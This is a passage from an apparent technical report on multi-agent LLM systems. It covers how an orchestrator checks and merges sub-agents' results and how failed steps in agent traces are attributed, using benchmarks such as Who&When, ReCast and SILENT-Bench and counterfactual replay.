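The subtasks can also overlap or leave gaps. If the hotel price includes breakfast and the meals sub-agent budgets for breakfast too, the plan counts it twice. If no subtask covers the journey from the airport, the total is too low, and no test fails because the tests cover only the existing subtasks.

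Even a large search can leave gaps that are hard to see. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares two ways of using Claude Mythos Preview agents to find security flaws in open-source software. Independent agents, each assigned a section of code, found 21 flaws. A team of 45 agents that chose where to look found 266, using about four times as many tokens, but missed nine of the 21 that the independent agents found.

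Finally, the orchestrator can drop or override a correct result, like the one that was told the right publication year for *A Gathering of Shadows* and chose another. Anthropic tested a related failure in groups of four agents that discussed two options and then voted. The facts all the agents had in common favored the wrong option, but individual agents held other facts that should have settled the matter. Groups of Claude Mythos 5 agents chose correctly in about 85% of 400 trials, and groups of other Claude models in 17% to 36%. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. These groups had no orchestrator, but an orchestrator that accepts what most of its sub-agents report could make the same mistake.

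### Promises and their conditions

Computer scientists can handle such problems with assume-guarantee reasoning, which they developed in the 1980s to verify programs made of several interacting parts. Each part guarantees a result under stated conditions. For example, the cheaper hotel guarantees a room if the guests arrive before 22:00. A test of the hotel subtask can check the guarantee, but the condition depends on the flight, so it can be checked only when the results are put back together.

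Number the subtasks in topological order. Let *A*ᵢ be the conditions of subtask *i*, *G*ᵢ its promise, and *E* the facts known at the start. The combination is sound if

*E* ∧ *G*₁ ∧ … ∧ *G*ᵢ₋₁ ⇒ *A*ᵢ for every *i*, and

*E* ∧ *G*₁ ∧ … ∧ *G*ₙ ⇒ the user's requirements.

The first line requires the starting facts and the earlier results to guarantee that each subtask's conditions hold. The all-cheap trip fails this requirement because its flight lands at 22:40, too late to reach the hotel by 22:00. The second line requires the results together to satisfy the user. The trip made up of preferred options fails this second requirement because it costs €1,740.

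The numbering prevents circular support. Suppose two research sub-agents report the same sales figure, each citing the other's summary as its source. Each report is right if the other is, but nothing else supports the figure.

An orchestrator can divide a shared limit in advance, giving each sub-agent its own limit. If the four spending limits add up to €1,600 and every sub-agent keeps to its own, the trip is sure to fit the budget. But a poor division can rule out good plans. With €400 each, the sub-agents would have to reject both flights and both hotels, although 11 combinations fit the full budget.

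### Checking the combination

The orchestrator can start by checking the interfaces between subtasks. It compares the output of one subtask with the assumptions made in the next, including units, dates, versions and any stated conditions, for every edge in the dependency graph. An ordinary program can do most of this if the outputs have the named and typed fields described earlier.

The orchestrator next checks global constraints, such as budgets, deadlines and length limits. It can also check coverage by listing everything the user asked for and noting which subtask supplies each item. The list will show any items that no subtask covers and any that two subtasks may have duplicated.

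The orchestrator should then test the whole result against the user's words, because the plan may be based on a misreading of them. For the trip, it could go through the itinerary hour by hour, which would reveal the locked hotel even if neither sub-agent had stated its assumption about arrival times. For software, testing the whole result means running features together, as the hidden tests in *SpecBench* did.

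The last step is to trace each claim in the result to the subtask output it came from, including which version of that output. If a claim has no source, the orchestrator added it. The orchestrator has overridden an output if a claim differs from its source, and dropped an output if no claim uses it. Either may be justified, but the orchestrator should record why. Tracing does not show that the outputs were right, so it cannot replace the earlier tests.

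### Merging travel plans

*Decompose, Plan in Parallel, and Merge* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) presents DPPM, a travel planner that checks constraints before and during merging. It separates local constraints, such as the type of room, from global ones, such as the budget. Four agents plan transport, accommodation, attractions and meals in parallel. Each proposes several plans and is told to leave money for the others. A program checks the plans and returns any violations for the agent to fix.

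Another agent then merges transport with attractions, then adds accommodation and finally meals. It tries the possible combinations of the proposed plans. The program checks the merged plans too, with up to ten rounds of corrections. If no combination passes every check, the system returns the one that passes the most.

The main test was TravelPlanner, a benchmark with 13 constraints, five of them global. The table shows the percentage of plans that met every constraint. In LLM-Modulo, an earlier method, one model writes the whole plan and revises it using the same checks.

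| Model | Direct answer | LLM-Modulo | DPPM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.8 | 36.7 | 58.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 6.6 | 39.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.7 | 57.8 | 76.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 17.8 | not tested | 87.2 |

Meeting most of the constraints was much easier than meeting all of them. When Qwen2.5-32B answered directly, its plans satisfied 79.5% of the "commonsense" constraints, but only 16.1% of the plans satisfied all of them.

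With the same model, removing the checks and corrections cut DPPM's score from 58.9% to 20.0%. Merging only the first plan from each agent lowered the score to 46.1%, and leaving out the instruction to save money for the other agents lowered it to 49.4%. Using several plans from each agent and telling agents to save money for the others therefore both help, but the checks and corrections matter most.

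Those checks were unusually good because the team adapted them from the benchmarks' own grading code, so a plan that passed them was almost certain to get full marks. An orchestrator that has to write its own checks may forget a constraint. The comparison with LLM-Modulo is fairer, since both systems used the same checks. DPPM could try more combinations, but it still beat LLM-Modulo when it merged only the first plans. On a modified version of another benchmark, ChinaTravel, DPPM led by 31 points on the easy requests and 13 on the hardest.

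### Many agents and one game

Most software projects don't come with a complete list of constraints. Anthropic gave teams of up to 80 agents 12 hours to build a text-based fantasy browser game. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and each team shared a forum and a code repository. To change the main version of the game, an agent had to open a pull request (a proposed set of edits) and get it merged.

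In the teams of 80, the Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and the Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but merged few of them. Their edits often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. The Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents merged most of theirs, mainly because they avoided editing the same files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 had agents that worked on shared files and still merged most of their changes.

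All the games were bad, with baffling interfaces and speeds that people could not follow. Giving the agents fixed roles, or making one of them chief executive, made little difference. A high merge rate means that the pieces fit into the same code, but someone still has to play the game to find out whether it is any good.

The agents also tended to make the same choices. In an early version of the experiment, 18 of 30 agents gave their branch (a separate line of work on the code) the same name, "mvp-game-loop". An orchestrator therefore can't count on identical agents with identical instructions to take on different parts of the work.

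### One checker for the parts and the whole

Putting results back together works best in machine-checked mathematics. People and agents write definitions, statements and proofs in a language such as Lean, and a small program called the kernel checks every step. The same kernel checks a lemma and the larger proof that uses it.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Prove2Me*, describe a platform that works much like assume-guarantee reasoning. An agent can submit a proof that relies on theorems nobody has proved yet. Lean confirms that the goal follows if those theorems hold, and each theorem becomes a separate task for any agent. Nobody can edit a published statement, so later edits cannot break the proofs that depend on it. Once agents have proved every theorem the goal relies on, the platform marks the goal as proved.

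Such a proof can be valid and still useless if one of its conditions is false. In one project, an agent relied on a theorem named "gotsman_linial", which a second agent then disproved. The first agent added a missing boundary condition, and the corrected theorem completed that branch of the proof.

In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents used Prove2Me to write the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic reports that in earlier attempts, agents lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. The successful run took 11 days and produced 13 million lines of Lean, with 29,511 theorems in the final proof.

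In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, more checking was needed after the Prove2Me platform displayed "Proved". The platform had compiled each proof separately, against only the statements of the theorems it used, so the team recompiled all the proofs and then built them as a single project. That build would have failed if the final theorem had relied on an unproved placeholder or on any axiom beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also ruled out circular reasoning between proofs, since Lean does not allow circular dependencies between files.

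The team then ran two outside tools, including nanoda, an independent version of the kernel. A second checker is useful because the first may have bugs. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) reports a bug that made Lean 4.33.1 display a bogus proof of the same theorem as correct.

The agents duplicated a lot of work here too. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one in another file word for word. Proving a lemma twice wastes effort but doesn't introduce an error, unlike counting a hotel twice in a budget.

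Formal proof can also test how well people have combined their own results. The original proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, ran to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how the company's engineers and mathematicians directed dozens of agents that wrote a complete Lean version in 24 days. The work exposed many small errors in the published articles, including missing conditions, and 34 problems that were more significant. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report that they found an issue in a published argument for that theorem and had to prove it another way.

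### What people still have to check

Lean can check that a proof establishes a statement, but not that the statement means what people intended. Lu, Tjoa and Cirac (2026), in *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory*, had a team of agents formalize a theorem about when two sets of matrices describe the same quantum states. In the first round, the agents assumed that the matrices met two normalization conditions at once, although in general one can impose either condition but not both. Lean accepted the proof because it was correct, but the theorem it proved covered far fewer cases than the physicists wanted. Many later lemmas depended on the extra assumption, so the agents had to reorganize much of the proof to remove it.

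The agents also got a definition wrong. The theorem compares states at every finite length, but the agents instead compared what happens as the length grows without limit. They could not repair the proof until the physicists pointed out that the definition was wrong.

The physicists found these problems by reading a 150-page blueprint, which states the mathematics in ordinary notation and links each statement to the code. They reviewed it six times and found 10 to 30 issues each time, mostly missing conditions, mismatched definitions and claims that were too general. In some places the Lean code was right but the blueprint no longer matched it, so the team added steps to keep the two consistent. Otherwise, people might approve a statement that differs from the one Lean checked.

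How much people have to read to check a result depends on its final statement. Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and a program confirmed that the proved version matches the standard one. A bad definition in the middle of the proof could have stopped the agents from finishing, but it could not have changed what they proved. In the tensor network project, the agents also defined the terms in the theorem's statement, so an error there could change its meaning. The classification needs similar care, because a definition that let extra groups onto the list would weaken the theorem.

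Chen and colleagues cite an audit in which only about 43% of proved statements were faithful to their source. On their platform, people therefore check the main theorem, its definitions and the most important lemmas before work begins. An agent that sees only the Lean code translates each statement back into ordinary mathematics, and a person compares the translation with the original.

An orchestrator could use the same method on the revenue comparison. A sub-agent shown the assembled figures and their dates, but not the user's question, might write that Cedar's revenue grew by 2.7% between calendar 2024 and the year to June 2025. Comparing that sentence with the question would show that the periods did not match.

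## Finding the failed step by reading the record of the run

When a wrong answer gets past every check, someone has to find out where the run went wrong. The method that takes the least compute is to give the trace to a language model and ask it to name the failed step. This doesn't require rerunning anything, so it works even if the websites and databases that the agents used have since changed.

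### What counts as the failed step

Who&When, a benchmark from 2025, supplied the definition that most later work uses. Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReCast*, state it precisely. Let *Z*(τ) be 1 if a run τ succeeds and 0 if it fails. Take a failed run, keep everything before step *t*, replace the action at step *t* with a corrected one, and let the system continue from there. If τₜ is the resulting run, the decisive step is

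*d* = min {*t* : *Z*(τₜ) = 1},

and the agent that acted at step *d* is the one responsible.

The run that ranked Cedar last has eight steps: the orchestrator's plan (step 1), the retrievals for Alder, Birch and Cedar (steps 2 to 4), two currency conversions (steps 5 and 6), the growth calculation (step 7) and the answer (step 8). Replacing $644m with $690m at step 4 changes Cedar's growth to 10.0% and corrects the ranking. The growth agent could also have corrected the ranking at step 7 by noticing the mismatched dates and asking for a new figure, but step 4 came earlier.

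Step 1 is harder to rule out, because a more detailed instruction might have saved the run even if the original one was perfectly clear. Taken literally, the definition would attribute almost every failure to the orchestrator, since an ideal first step can prevent most later mistakes. The correction therefore has to repair something that was wrong at that step. *AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) requires a minimal correction that fixes the local error without revealing the solution. Under this rule, step 1 is decisive if the orchestrator left out the word "calendar", and step 4 is decisive if it gave the exact dates.

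### The first results

Who&When contains 184 failed runs on questions that require web research and other tools. In 126 of them, a program called CaptainAgent assembled a new team of agents for the question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a fixed team that people designed, which makes 127 systems, counting each new team separately. Experts spent about 84 hours, or 27 minutes per run, labeling the responsible agent and the decisive step. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels, so even a very good attribution method would probably fail to match some of them.

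The benchmark came with three ways of questioning a model:

- The whole-log method shows the model the entire trace and asks for the agent and the step. It needs only one call, but the model has to find one mistake in a long text.
- The step-by-step method shows the trace up to each step in turn and asks whether that step contains the mistake, stopping at the first yes. The model can concentrate on one action, but does not see the consequences.
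- Binary search asks which half of the trace contains the mistake, then divides that half again. A trace of 52 steps takes about six calls. However, the filing that Cedar's retriever misread and the ranking that revealed the error could be in different halves.

At best, these methods identified the right agent in 53.5% of the runs and the right step in 14.2%. Naagarajan and Streif report the best step accuracy for each part of the benchmark. It was 25.5% for the assembled teams, whose runs average about 9 steps, and 8.8% for the fixed team, whose runs average about 52. Random guessing would have scored 12.0% and 4.2%, respectively.

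### Scores in 2026

Newer models do better, and attributors trained for the task do better still. The table shows how often each method identified the right step. Most of the results come from tests by Jin and colleagues. TraceElephant is a benchmark with fuller traces of the same two kinds of system, and Who&When Pro consists of runs with planted errors.

| Method | Who&When, assembled teams | Who&When, fixed team | TraceElephant, assembled teams | TraceElephant, fixed team | Who&When Pro |
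|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first step | 16.1% | 1.7% | 7.1% | 6.7% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, whole log | 27.4% | 18.4% | 14.9% | 8.1% | 33.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, step by step | 32.0% | 19.0% | 29.4% | 15.9% | 63.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, step by step | 29.8% | 21.3% | 23.9% | 11.1% | 62.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, step by step | 32.3% | 17.2% | 25.9% | 18.9% | 60.3% |
| AgenTracer-8B | 37.3% | 20.7% | not tested | not tested | not tested |
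| ReCast | 45.4% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 27.0% | 91.4% |

Stronger models reach similar levels on Who&When from a prompt alone. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested these models, among others:

| Model | Agent, assembled teams | Step, assembled teams | Agent, fixed team | Step, fixed team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
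| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 27.0% | 7.9% | 60.7% | 7.1% |

These scores are not directly comparable with ReCast's. The percentages imply test sets of 63 and 28 runs, about half of each part, so Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 5 on the fixed team is a single run. The accuracy for agents also needs care, because a model can do fairly well on a fixed team just by naming an agent that is often at fault. Gemma 3 4B, a very small model, named the right agent in 60.7% of the fixed team's runs but almost never found the step.

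Zheng and colleagues also found that small models' internal activations, the numbers they compute while processing text, contain more information about the failed step than their answers do. With the best of three prompts, Qwen2.5-7B identified the failed step in 14.3% of the assembled teams' runs. A simple classifier using the same model's activations identified it in 47.6%. But they trained the classifier on labeled runs from the same benchmark, so it may have partly learned where in a run the failed step usually occurs. They did not compare it with a classifier given only the position of each step.

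### How trained attributors get their labels

Labeling by hand takes 27 minutes a run, which is too slow to produce thousands of training examples. Zhang and colleagues automated it in two ways. For a failed run, an analyzer model receives the trace, any error messages and the correct solution. Starting at the first step, it proposes a minimal correction to one step at a time, and the system reruns the rest, until a correction makes the run succeed. The step corrected becomes the label. For a successful run, a program corrupts the action at a randomly chosen step and lets the run continue. If the run fails, that step becomes the label.

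This gave them more than 2,000 labeled failures from six multi-agent systems. They used the failures to train AgenTracer-8B, a version of the small model Qwen3-8B, with rewards for naming the right agent and step. When they passed its diagnoses back to existing systems such as MetaGPT, performance rose by 4.8% to 14.2%.

Both kinds of label have weaknesses. An analyzer that knows the solution may reveal part of it when correcting an early step. That could save the run even though the original step was sound, and the label would then be too early. Corrupting a good run avoids this problem, but planted errors may be easier to recognize than natural ones. *Who&When Pro* (2026) uses only planted errors. It produced 12,326 labeled runs by replaying successful runs exactly up to a certain point and then injecting a failure.

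The scores on Who&When Pro suggest that planted errors are easier to find than natural ones. GPT-5.6 Luna had no training on the benchmark, yet it scored about twice as high on it as on Who&When's assembled teams. Shorter runs explain part of the difference. The text runs in Who&When Pro average 5.9 steps, and random guessing finds the right step about a quarter of the time. ReCast reached its 91.4% after training on other runs with errors planted in the same way, so its score is weak evidence of how well it would do on natural failures.

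For Who&When and TraceElephant, Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on 1,496 natural failures and 1,044 successes. To label the failures, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 each read the runs and named the failed step. All three agreed on 766 runs, two agreed on 346, and people reviewed the remaining 384. About three quarters of the labels therefore rest on agreement between models, which often make the same mistakes. Still, ReCast beat every other method the team tested on the human labels in Who&When, probably helped by training on runs from the same two kinds of system.

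ReCast passes the trace through Qwen3.5-27B and records the model's activations for each action at several depths of the network, rather than asking it for an answer. It then compares these activations with the average for successful runs, and a small second network scores every step in the context of the whole trace. The scores rank the steps, which can be more useful than a single guess. On TraceElephant's assembled teams, ReCast ranked the failed step first in 35.7% of runs and among the top five in 78.0%. These runs are fairly short, though, so five guesses would often include the right step by chance.

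### What a full trace adds

Many attribution benchmarks supply only part of the trace, often little more than the agents' messages. TraceElephant also records the complete input to each agent action, the output and the related tool calls, along with the task, the agents' configuration and the design of the system. For the Cedar run, each kind of record answers a different question:

| Record | What it shows |
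|---|---|
| The retriever's message | It returned $644m for 2025 |
| The retriever's input | Whether the orchestrator asked for the calendar year |
| The tool call | Which period the retriever searched for |
| The tool result | That the column heading was "year ended 30 June 2025" |
| The configuration | Whether the retriever's standing instructions define "2025" |

An attributor that saw only the message would have to guess whether to blame the orchestrator, the retriever or the database. In the TraceElephant study, Zheng and colleagues report that complete traces substantially improved attribution. The scores in the earlier table cannot confirm this because TraceElephant and Who&When use different runs.

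### A rule that reads nothing

Naagarajan and Streif (October 2026) show that an attributor can get a high score without reading the trace. They built a benchmark, SILENT-Bench, from the simulated airline and retail customers of τ-bench. A task succeeds only if the database ends in the required state, so a program can check after each step whether the correct actions could still produce that state. If a step makes this impossible, the program labels it as decisive.

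In most failed runs, the answer never changes. Of 596 failures by agents running Llama 3.1 8B, this test could verify a decisive step in only 66 (11.1%). In most of the others, the agent stopped before finishing the task, often by transferring the customer to a human. By convention, the label for such a failure is the point where the agent stopped, normally at or near the end of the run.

A rule that always names the last step therefore does very well. On three other sets of runs, in which most failures were omissions, it was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, more often than any attributor the team tested there, including GPT-4o. On two sets where harmful actions were more common, it was right 15% and 41% of the time. Among 38 failures with a verified decisive step, the best rule based on position scored 44%, about as well as random guessing, which scored 43% because the runs were short.

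Many of the attributors' errors on omissions arose because they and the labels defined the decisive step differently. GPT-4o tended to look for an early cause, while the label marked the point of giving up. When the team gave a Mistral model the label's definition, its accuracy on omissions rose from 41% to 85% on one set and from 5% to 31% on another.

### Correcting the score for position

Naagarajan and Streif's remedy is to subtract what a position rule would have scored. They test three rules, which always name the first, middle or last step. The positional lift of an attributor *f* is

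*L*(*f*) = accuracy of *f* − accuracy of the best position rule.

To keep the choice of rule from depending on the runs that test it, they also pick the best rule on a random half of the runs, score it on the other half and average over many such splits. Here is an invented example, too small for splitting:

| Run | Number of steps | Labeled step | Attributor's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 6 | 6 |
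| B | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| C | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| D | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| E | 9 | 3 | 3 |

The attributor is right in four runs out of five, or 80%. Always naming the last step is also right in four, so the lift is zero. If the labels were spread out so that no position rule was right more than once, the same 80% would be a lift of 60 points. Reading the record brought no overall gain on these five runs, but the attributor may still have used the content, since in run E it found a step that the rule missed.

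Naagarajan and Streif applied the correction to published results on Who&When. The last column shows whether the gain is clear after allowing for the small number of runs.

| Method | Part of Who&When | Accuracy | Lift in points | Clear gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAFFLES | Assembled teams | 51.6% | +35.7 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, given the correct answer | Assembled teams | 42.9% | +27.0 | Yes |
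| CORRECT | Assembled teams | 38.1% | +22.2 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B, without the answer | Assembled teams | 37.3% | +21.4 | Yes |
| Best original method | Assembled teams | 25.4% | +9.5 | No |
| CHIEF | Fixed team | 29.3% | +17.2 | Yes |
| RAFFLES | Fixed team | 27.6% | +15.5 | Yes |
| AgenTracer-8B | Fixed team | 20.7% | +8.6 | No |
| CORRECT | Fixed team | 17.2% | +5.1 | No |
| Best original method | Fixed team | 8.6% | −3.4 | No |

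Six of the ten results still hold. A tougher comparison would include more rules, such as always naming the second step. On the assembled teams, that rule scores 26.0%, slightly above the best original method but clearly below the specialized systems.

ReCast came out too late to include in this table, but the same subtraction gives it a lift of roughly 29 points on the assembled teams and 21 on the fixed team. These figures are approximate because Jin and colleagues left out two runs and counted only model actions as steps.

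The attributors that Naagarajan and Streif ran themselves did less well. Of their 30 pairings of a method and a set of runs, only six showed a clear gain after correction for the number of tests. In all six, a model was looking for the first wrong step in a written mathematics solution rather than in an agent trace.

### Failures without a guilty step

The failures not counted among the 66 out of 596 may still contain identifiable mistakes, because SILENT-Bench tests whether a step made success impossible. That is stricter than testing whether correcting the step would have led to success. Cedar's retriever changed nothing outside the system, and the right figure was available until the writer sent the answer, so step 4 is decisive under the Who&When definition but would not count as a point of no return.

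The share of verifiable steps also depends heavily on the setting. For Llama 3.1 8B, it was 36.4% on airline tasks and 2.3% on retail tasks. For GPT-4.1 on the newer τ²-bench, it was 63.3% on retail tasks and 87.4% on telecom tasks. For a coding agent that fixed bugs in real software, it was 7.6% when the reference repair had to make the tests pass and 52.4% when it only had to fit the changed code.

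Omissions are also a problem for the Who&When definition. Suppose an agent looks up a customer's reservation, exchanges a few messages and hands the customer to a human without changing the booking. Replacing the handover with the booking change might make the run succeed, but so might making the change several steps earlier. The earliest step where this correction works is the agent's first chance to act, even though there was nothing wrong with waiting. The agent gave up at the last step, but an earlier misunderstanding may have caused that.

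For this kind of failure, a single step number is less useful to an engineer than a record of which required action was missing, when the agent could first have taken it, and when it stopped trying. The Cedar run contains an omission as well as a mistake, because no agent compared the reporting periods before the growth calculation. That check could reasonably have happened at any step between the retrieval and the calculation, so the fix is to add it to the workflow, whichever agent carries it out.

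### Several errors in one run

Many runs also contain more than one mistake. Naagarajan and Streif counted the errors that people had marked in TRAIL, a collection of 143 agent traces. About 81% of the traces had more than one error, and the average was four. Some of these errors cause others, so a list of errors is more useful if it shows how they are connected.

Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, learn these connections from many annotated failures. They draw an arrow from error type *A* to error type *B* if *A* usually comes first and *B* is more common in runs that contain *A*. The strength of the arrow is

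*w* = √(*P* × (P(*B* | *A*) − P(*B* | not *A*))),

where *P* is the share of runs containing both errors in which *A* came first. Suppose that 20 of 100 failed runs have a wrong reporting period, and 15 of these 20 also have a wrong ranking, compared with 16 of the other 80. The difference in frequency is 0.75 − 0.20 = 0.55. If the wrong period came first in 14 of the 15 runs with both errors, *P* is 0.93 and *w* is 0.72. On TRAIL, the team kept arrows with a strength of at least 0.35.

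Such an arrow may only reflect a common cause, so the team tested some of the arrows. One model repaired error *A* in a trace and continued the run from there, and another judged whether *B* had disappeared. Because tool results stayed fixed, the test would miss the link in the Cedar run if the retriever had searched for the wrong period. The corrected search would still return $644m.

To diagnose a new run, a model first lists the errors it finds, using the arrows as guidance. A second prompt then names errors likely to follow from those, and the model checks whether the trace contains them. The table shows results with and without this method on the research questions in TRAIL.

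| Model | Error types found (F1) | Location accuracy | Type and location both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 25.8 → 37.2 | 16.9 → 28.0 | 4.6 → 9.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 24.1 → 34.2 | 23.8 → 25.7 | 3.8 → 12.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.5 → 42.1 | 35.7 → 30.2 | 13.7 → 15.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 37.1 → 30.3 | 34.2 → 23.8 | 12.7 → 7.4 |

EDGE helps more with identifying the type of error than with locating it. On long software traces, none of the eight models in the main comparison got both the type and location right more than about 2% of the time. On MAST's traces, seven of eight models found more of the real errors with EDGE, but overall accuracy fell for seven of the eight because the models also reported more errors that were not there. Hou and colleagues also built the arrows from 80% of the traces and tested two models on the rest. Both still improved at finding error types,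 so those gains do not come only from having seen the test runs.

Engineers can also use the tested arrows to decide what to repair. In one example from MAST, removing a mismatch between an agent's reasoning and its action made the run less likely to end too early. Fixing the mismatch would be a better use of time than telling the agent not to stop early.

### Noticing silent failures

Nobody looks for the cause of a failure that nobody has noticed. Naagarajan and Streif therefore also tested whether an agent's internal activations can reveal that a run has failed. Their method needs no examples of failure. It records the activations *h*ₜ just before each action, then measures how far they are from those in runs known to have succeeded:

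*z*ₜ = ‖(*h*ₜ − μ)/σ‖ / √*n*.

μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of each activation over the successful runs, and *n* is the number of activations. A run's suspicion score is its highest value of *z*ₜ. On 660 runs, 64 of them successful, this score separated failures from successes with an AUROC of 0.79. The number of steps alone gave 0.72, the length of the transcript 0.64, and a comparison of the text with successful runs 0.55.

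The AUROC was lower, at only 0.62, among failures in which no tool had returned an error, which is where detection matters most. False alarms are also a problem. A version that also used the text and tool errors caught 63% of failures while wrongly flagging 10% of successes. If 5% of runs failed, only a quarter of its alarms would be real, and if 1% failed, only 6% would be.

The suspicion score is also poor at identifying the failed step. On the retail runs, the highest-scoring action was the labeled step only 12% of the time. The method requires a new reference for each agent and access to the model's activations, which companies that offer models online do not normally provide. It is best suited to choosing which runs a person should review first.

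### A working procedure

Logging has to start before anything fails. The log should include at least every message between agents, every tool call with its full result, and the complete input and output of every model call. The system should also save the user's request, each agent's instructions and model version, and the dependency graph with the version of every output. Saving the state of files and databases lets developers restart the run later from a suspected step.

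Whoever asks a model to read the trace should provide the correct answer if they have it. AgenTracer-8B did better with the answer than without it, by between five and six points on the assembled teams. Going step by step is usually worth the extra calls, since it beat the whole-log method for GPT-5.6 Luna on all five sets of runs in the first table, although the gain on Who&When's fixed team was tiny. The model also needs to know what counts as a decisive step and how to report an omission. These questions cover the main possibilities:

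| Question for the model | A good answer for the Cedar run |
|---|---|
| Which requirement does the result violate? | The growth rates should compare calendar years |
| Which output was the first to contain the problem? | Step 4, Cedar's revenue for 2025 |
| Were that step's instructions and inputs correct? | The orchestrator did not specify a calendar year |
| Which necessary action did no agent take? | Comparing the periods before calculating growth |
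| Which steps could be decisive, and what is the smallest correction for each? | Step 1, add the dates; step 4, use the calendar-year figure |

The model should quote the trace for every claim, so that a program can check that the quoted text appears there. It should also be allowed to answer that no single step was decisive, or that there was no mistake. Including a few successful runs shows whether it ever gives either answer.

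Even strong models pick the wrong step in about half of the short runs in Who&When and roughly two thirds of the long ones. An engineer should treat a model's answer as a list of possible failed steps and test the most likely ones by rerunning the system from each, especially before changing a prompt that many other tasks use.

Published scores may not apply to a different system, so an attributor is worth testing on the system where it will be used. *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that can inject faults into an existing workflow at agent messages, tool calls and model calls. A team could plant 50 faults, count how many the attributor finds, and compare that with the number found by always naming the first, middle or last step. Planted faults tend to be easier to find, so the test should also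 include some natural failures that people have diagnosed by hand.

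## Finding the failed step by re-running from the middle

A model that reads a trace can only suggest where a run went wrong, but counterfactual replay can test that suggestion. An engineer restores the run to its state just before the suspected step, changes one action and lets the system continue. AgenTracer used a version of this method to label failed runs for training, but an engineer can also use it to diagnose a single failure.

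### Replaying the Cedar run

Language models are random enough that a corrected run might succeed only because the system got a second try. The engineer therefore continues the run several times from the corrected action and, as a control, the same number of times from the original action, then subtracts the original action's success rate from the corrected action's.

Suppose that a reading of the Cedar trace leaves two suspects. At step 1, the orchestrator asked for "Cedar's 2025 revenue" without giving dates, and at step 4 the retriever returned $644m. Ten continuations of each kind might give these invented results:

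| Step | Correction | Success with the correction | Success with the original action | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Give the exact dates | 8 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 30 points |
| 4 | Return $690m | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 80 points |

The engineer needs the placebo to see that correcting step 4 helps more than correcting step 1, because the two corrections give almost equally good results. Restarting from step 1 makes the retriever search again, and half the time it finds the calendar-year figure despite the vague instruction. After step 4 the wrong figure is already in place, so the run recovers only if a later agent notices the dates.

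The agents have to continue running from the point of the change, because editing a finished trace would not show whether they would have repeated the error or recovered from it. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that search for evidence over several rounds, replaces a document or query in one round and resumes the agent in the next.

### What has to be restored

| Part of the state | What can happen without it |
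|---|---|
| Files and databases | The agent sees changes from after the step |
| Each agent's context and memory | An agent has forgotten its instructions or already knows the outcome |
| Logins, open connections and cached data | A request that worked in the original run fails |
| Date and time | A login expires or "this year" means a different year |
| Position in any random-number sequence | A simulated tool fails at a different moment |
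| Versions of the models, prompts and tools | The replay tests a different system |

Missing state can be hard to notice. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) re-executed the recorded code from 71 failed AppWorld runs without calling any model. With the recorded settings, 42 runs matched the originals in printed output, database changes and final verdict. Resetting the random-number generator before every interaction raised this to 68. Most of the mismatches under the recorded settings involved login tokens with randomly chosen expiry times, which changed the printed text. In 24 of these 25 runs, the final database changes and verdict still matched. Four other runs matched in printed text and verdict but left different rows in the database.

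One run matched on all three counts under both settings, but its two reconstructions still differed. The run logged in 20 times, and one reconstruction received 20 different tokens while the other received the same token every time. Liu and Lu then logged out with the latest token and tried to create a playlist with the first one. The request worked in the reconstruction with 20 different tokens and failed in the other.

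Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, found a similar problem in an environment whose tools fail at random. They restored 24 saved states from byte-identical snapshots, using the same random seeds as the original runs. The restored run differed from the original in 9 of the 24 states when the tool failure rate was 5%, and in 20 when it was 20%. The snapshots did not record how far each run had advanced through its random-number sequence, and saving that position removed every difference. Five copies of the same snapshot always agreed with one another, so comparing copies would not have exposed the mistake.

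The engineer can't access some of the state. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp re-sent identical requests with the same seed to a model on another company's servers, none of four comparisons reproduced the original reply. As Zhang points out in the survey of credit assignment, giving a model the old text again is also not the same as resuming its original computation. But the engineer can compare average success rates without repeating the original run word for word, as long as both branches start from the same state and draw their randomness in the same way.

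### When the difference is a causal effect

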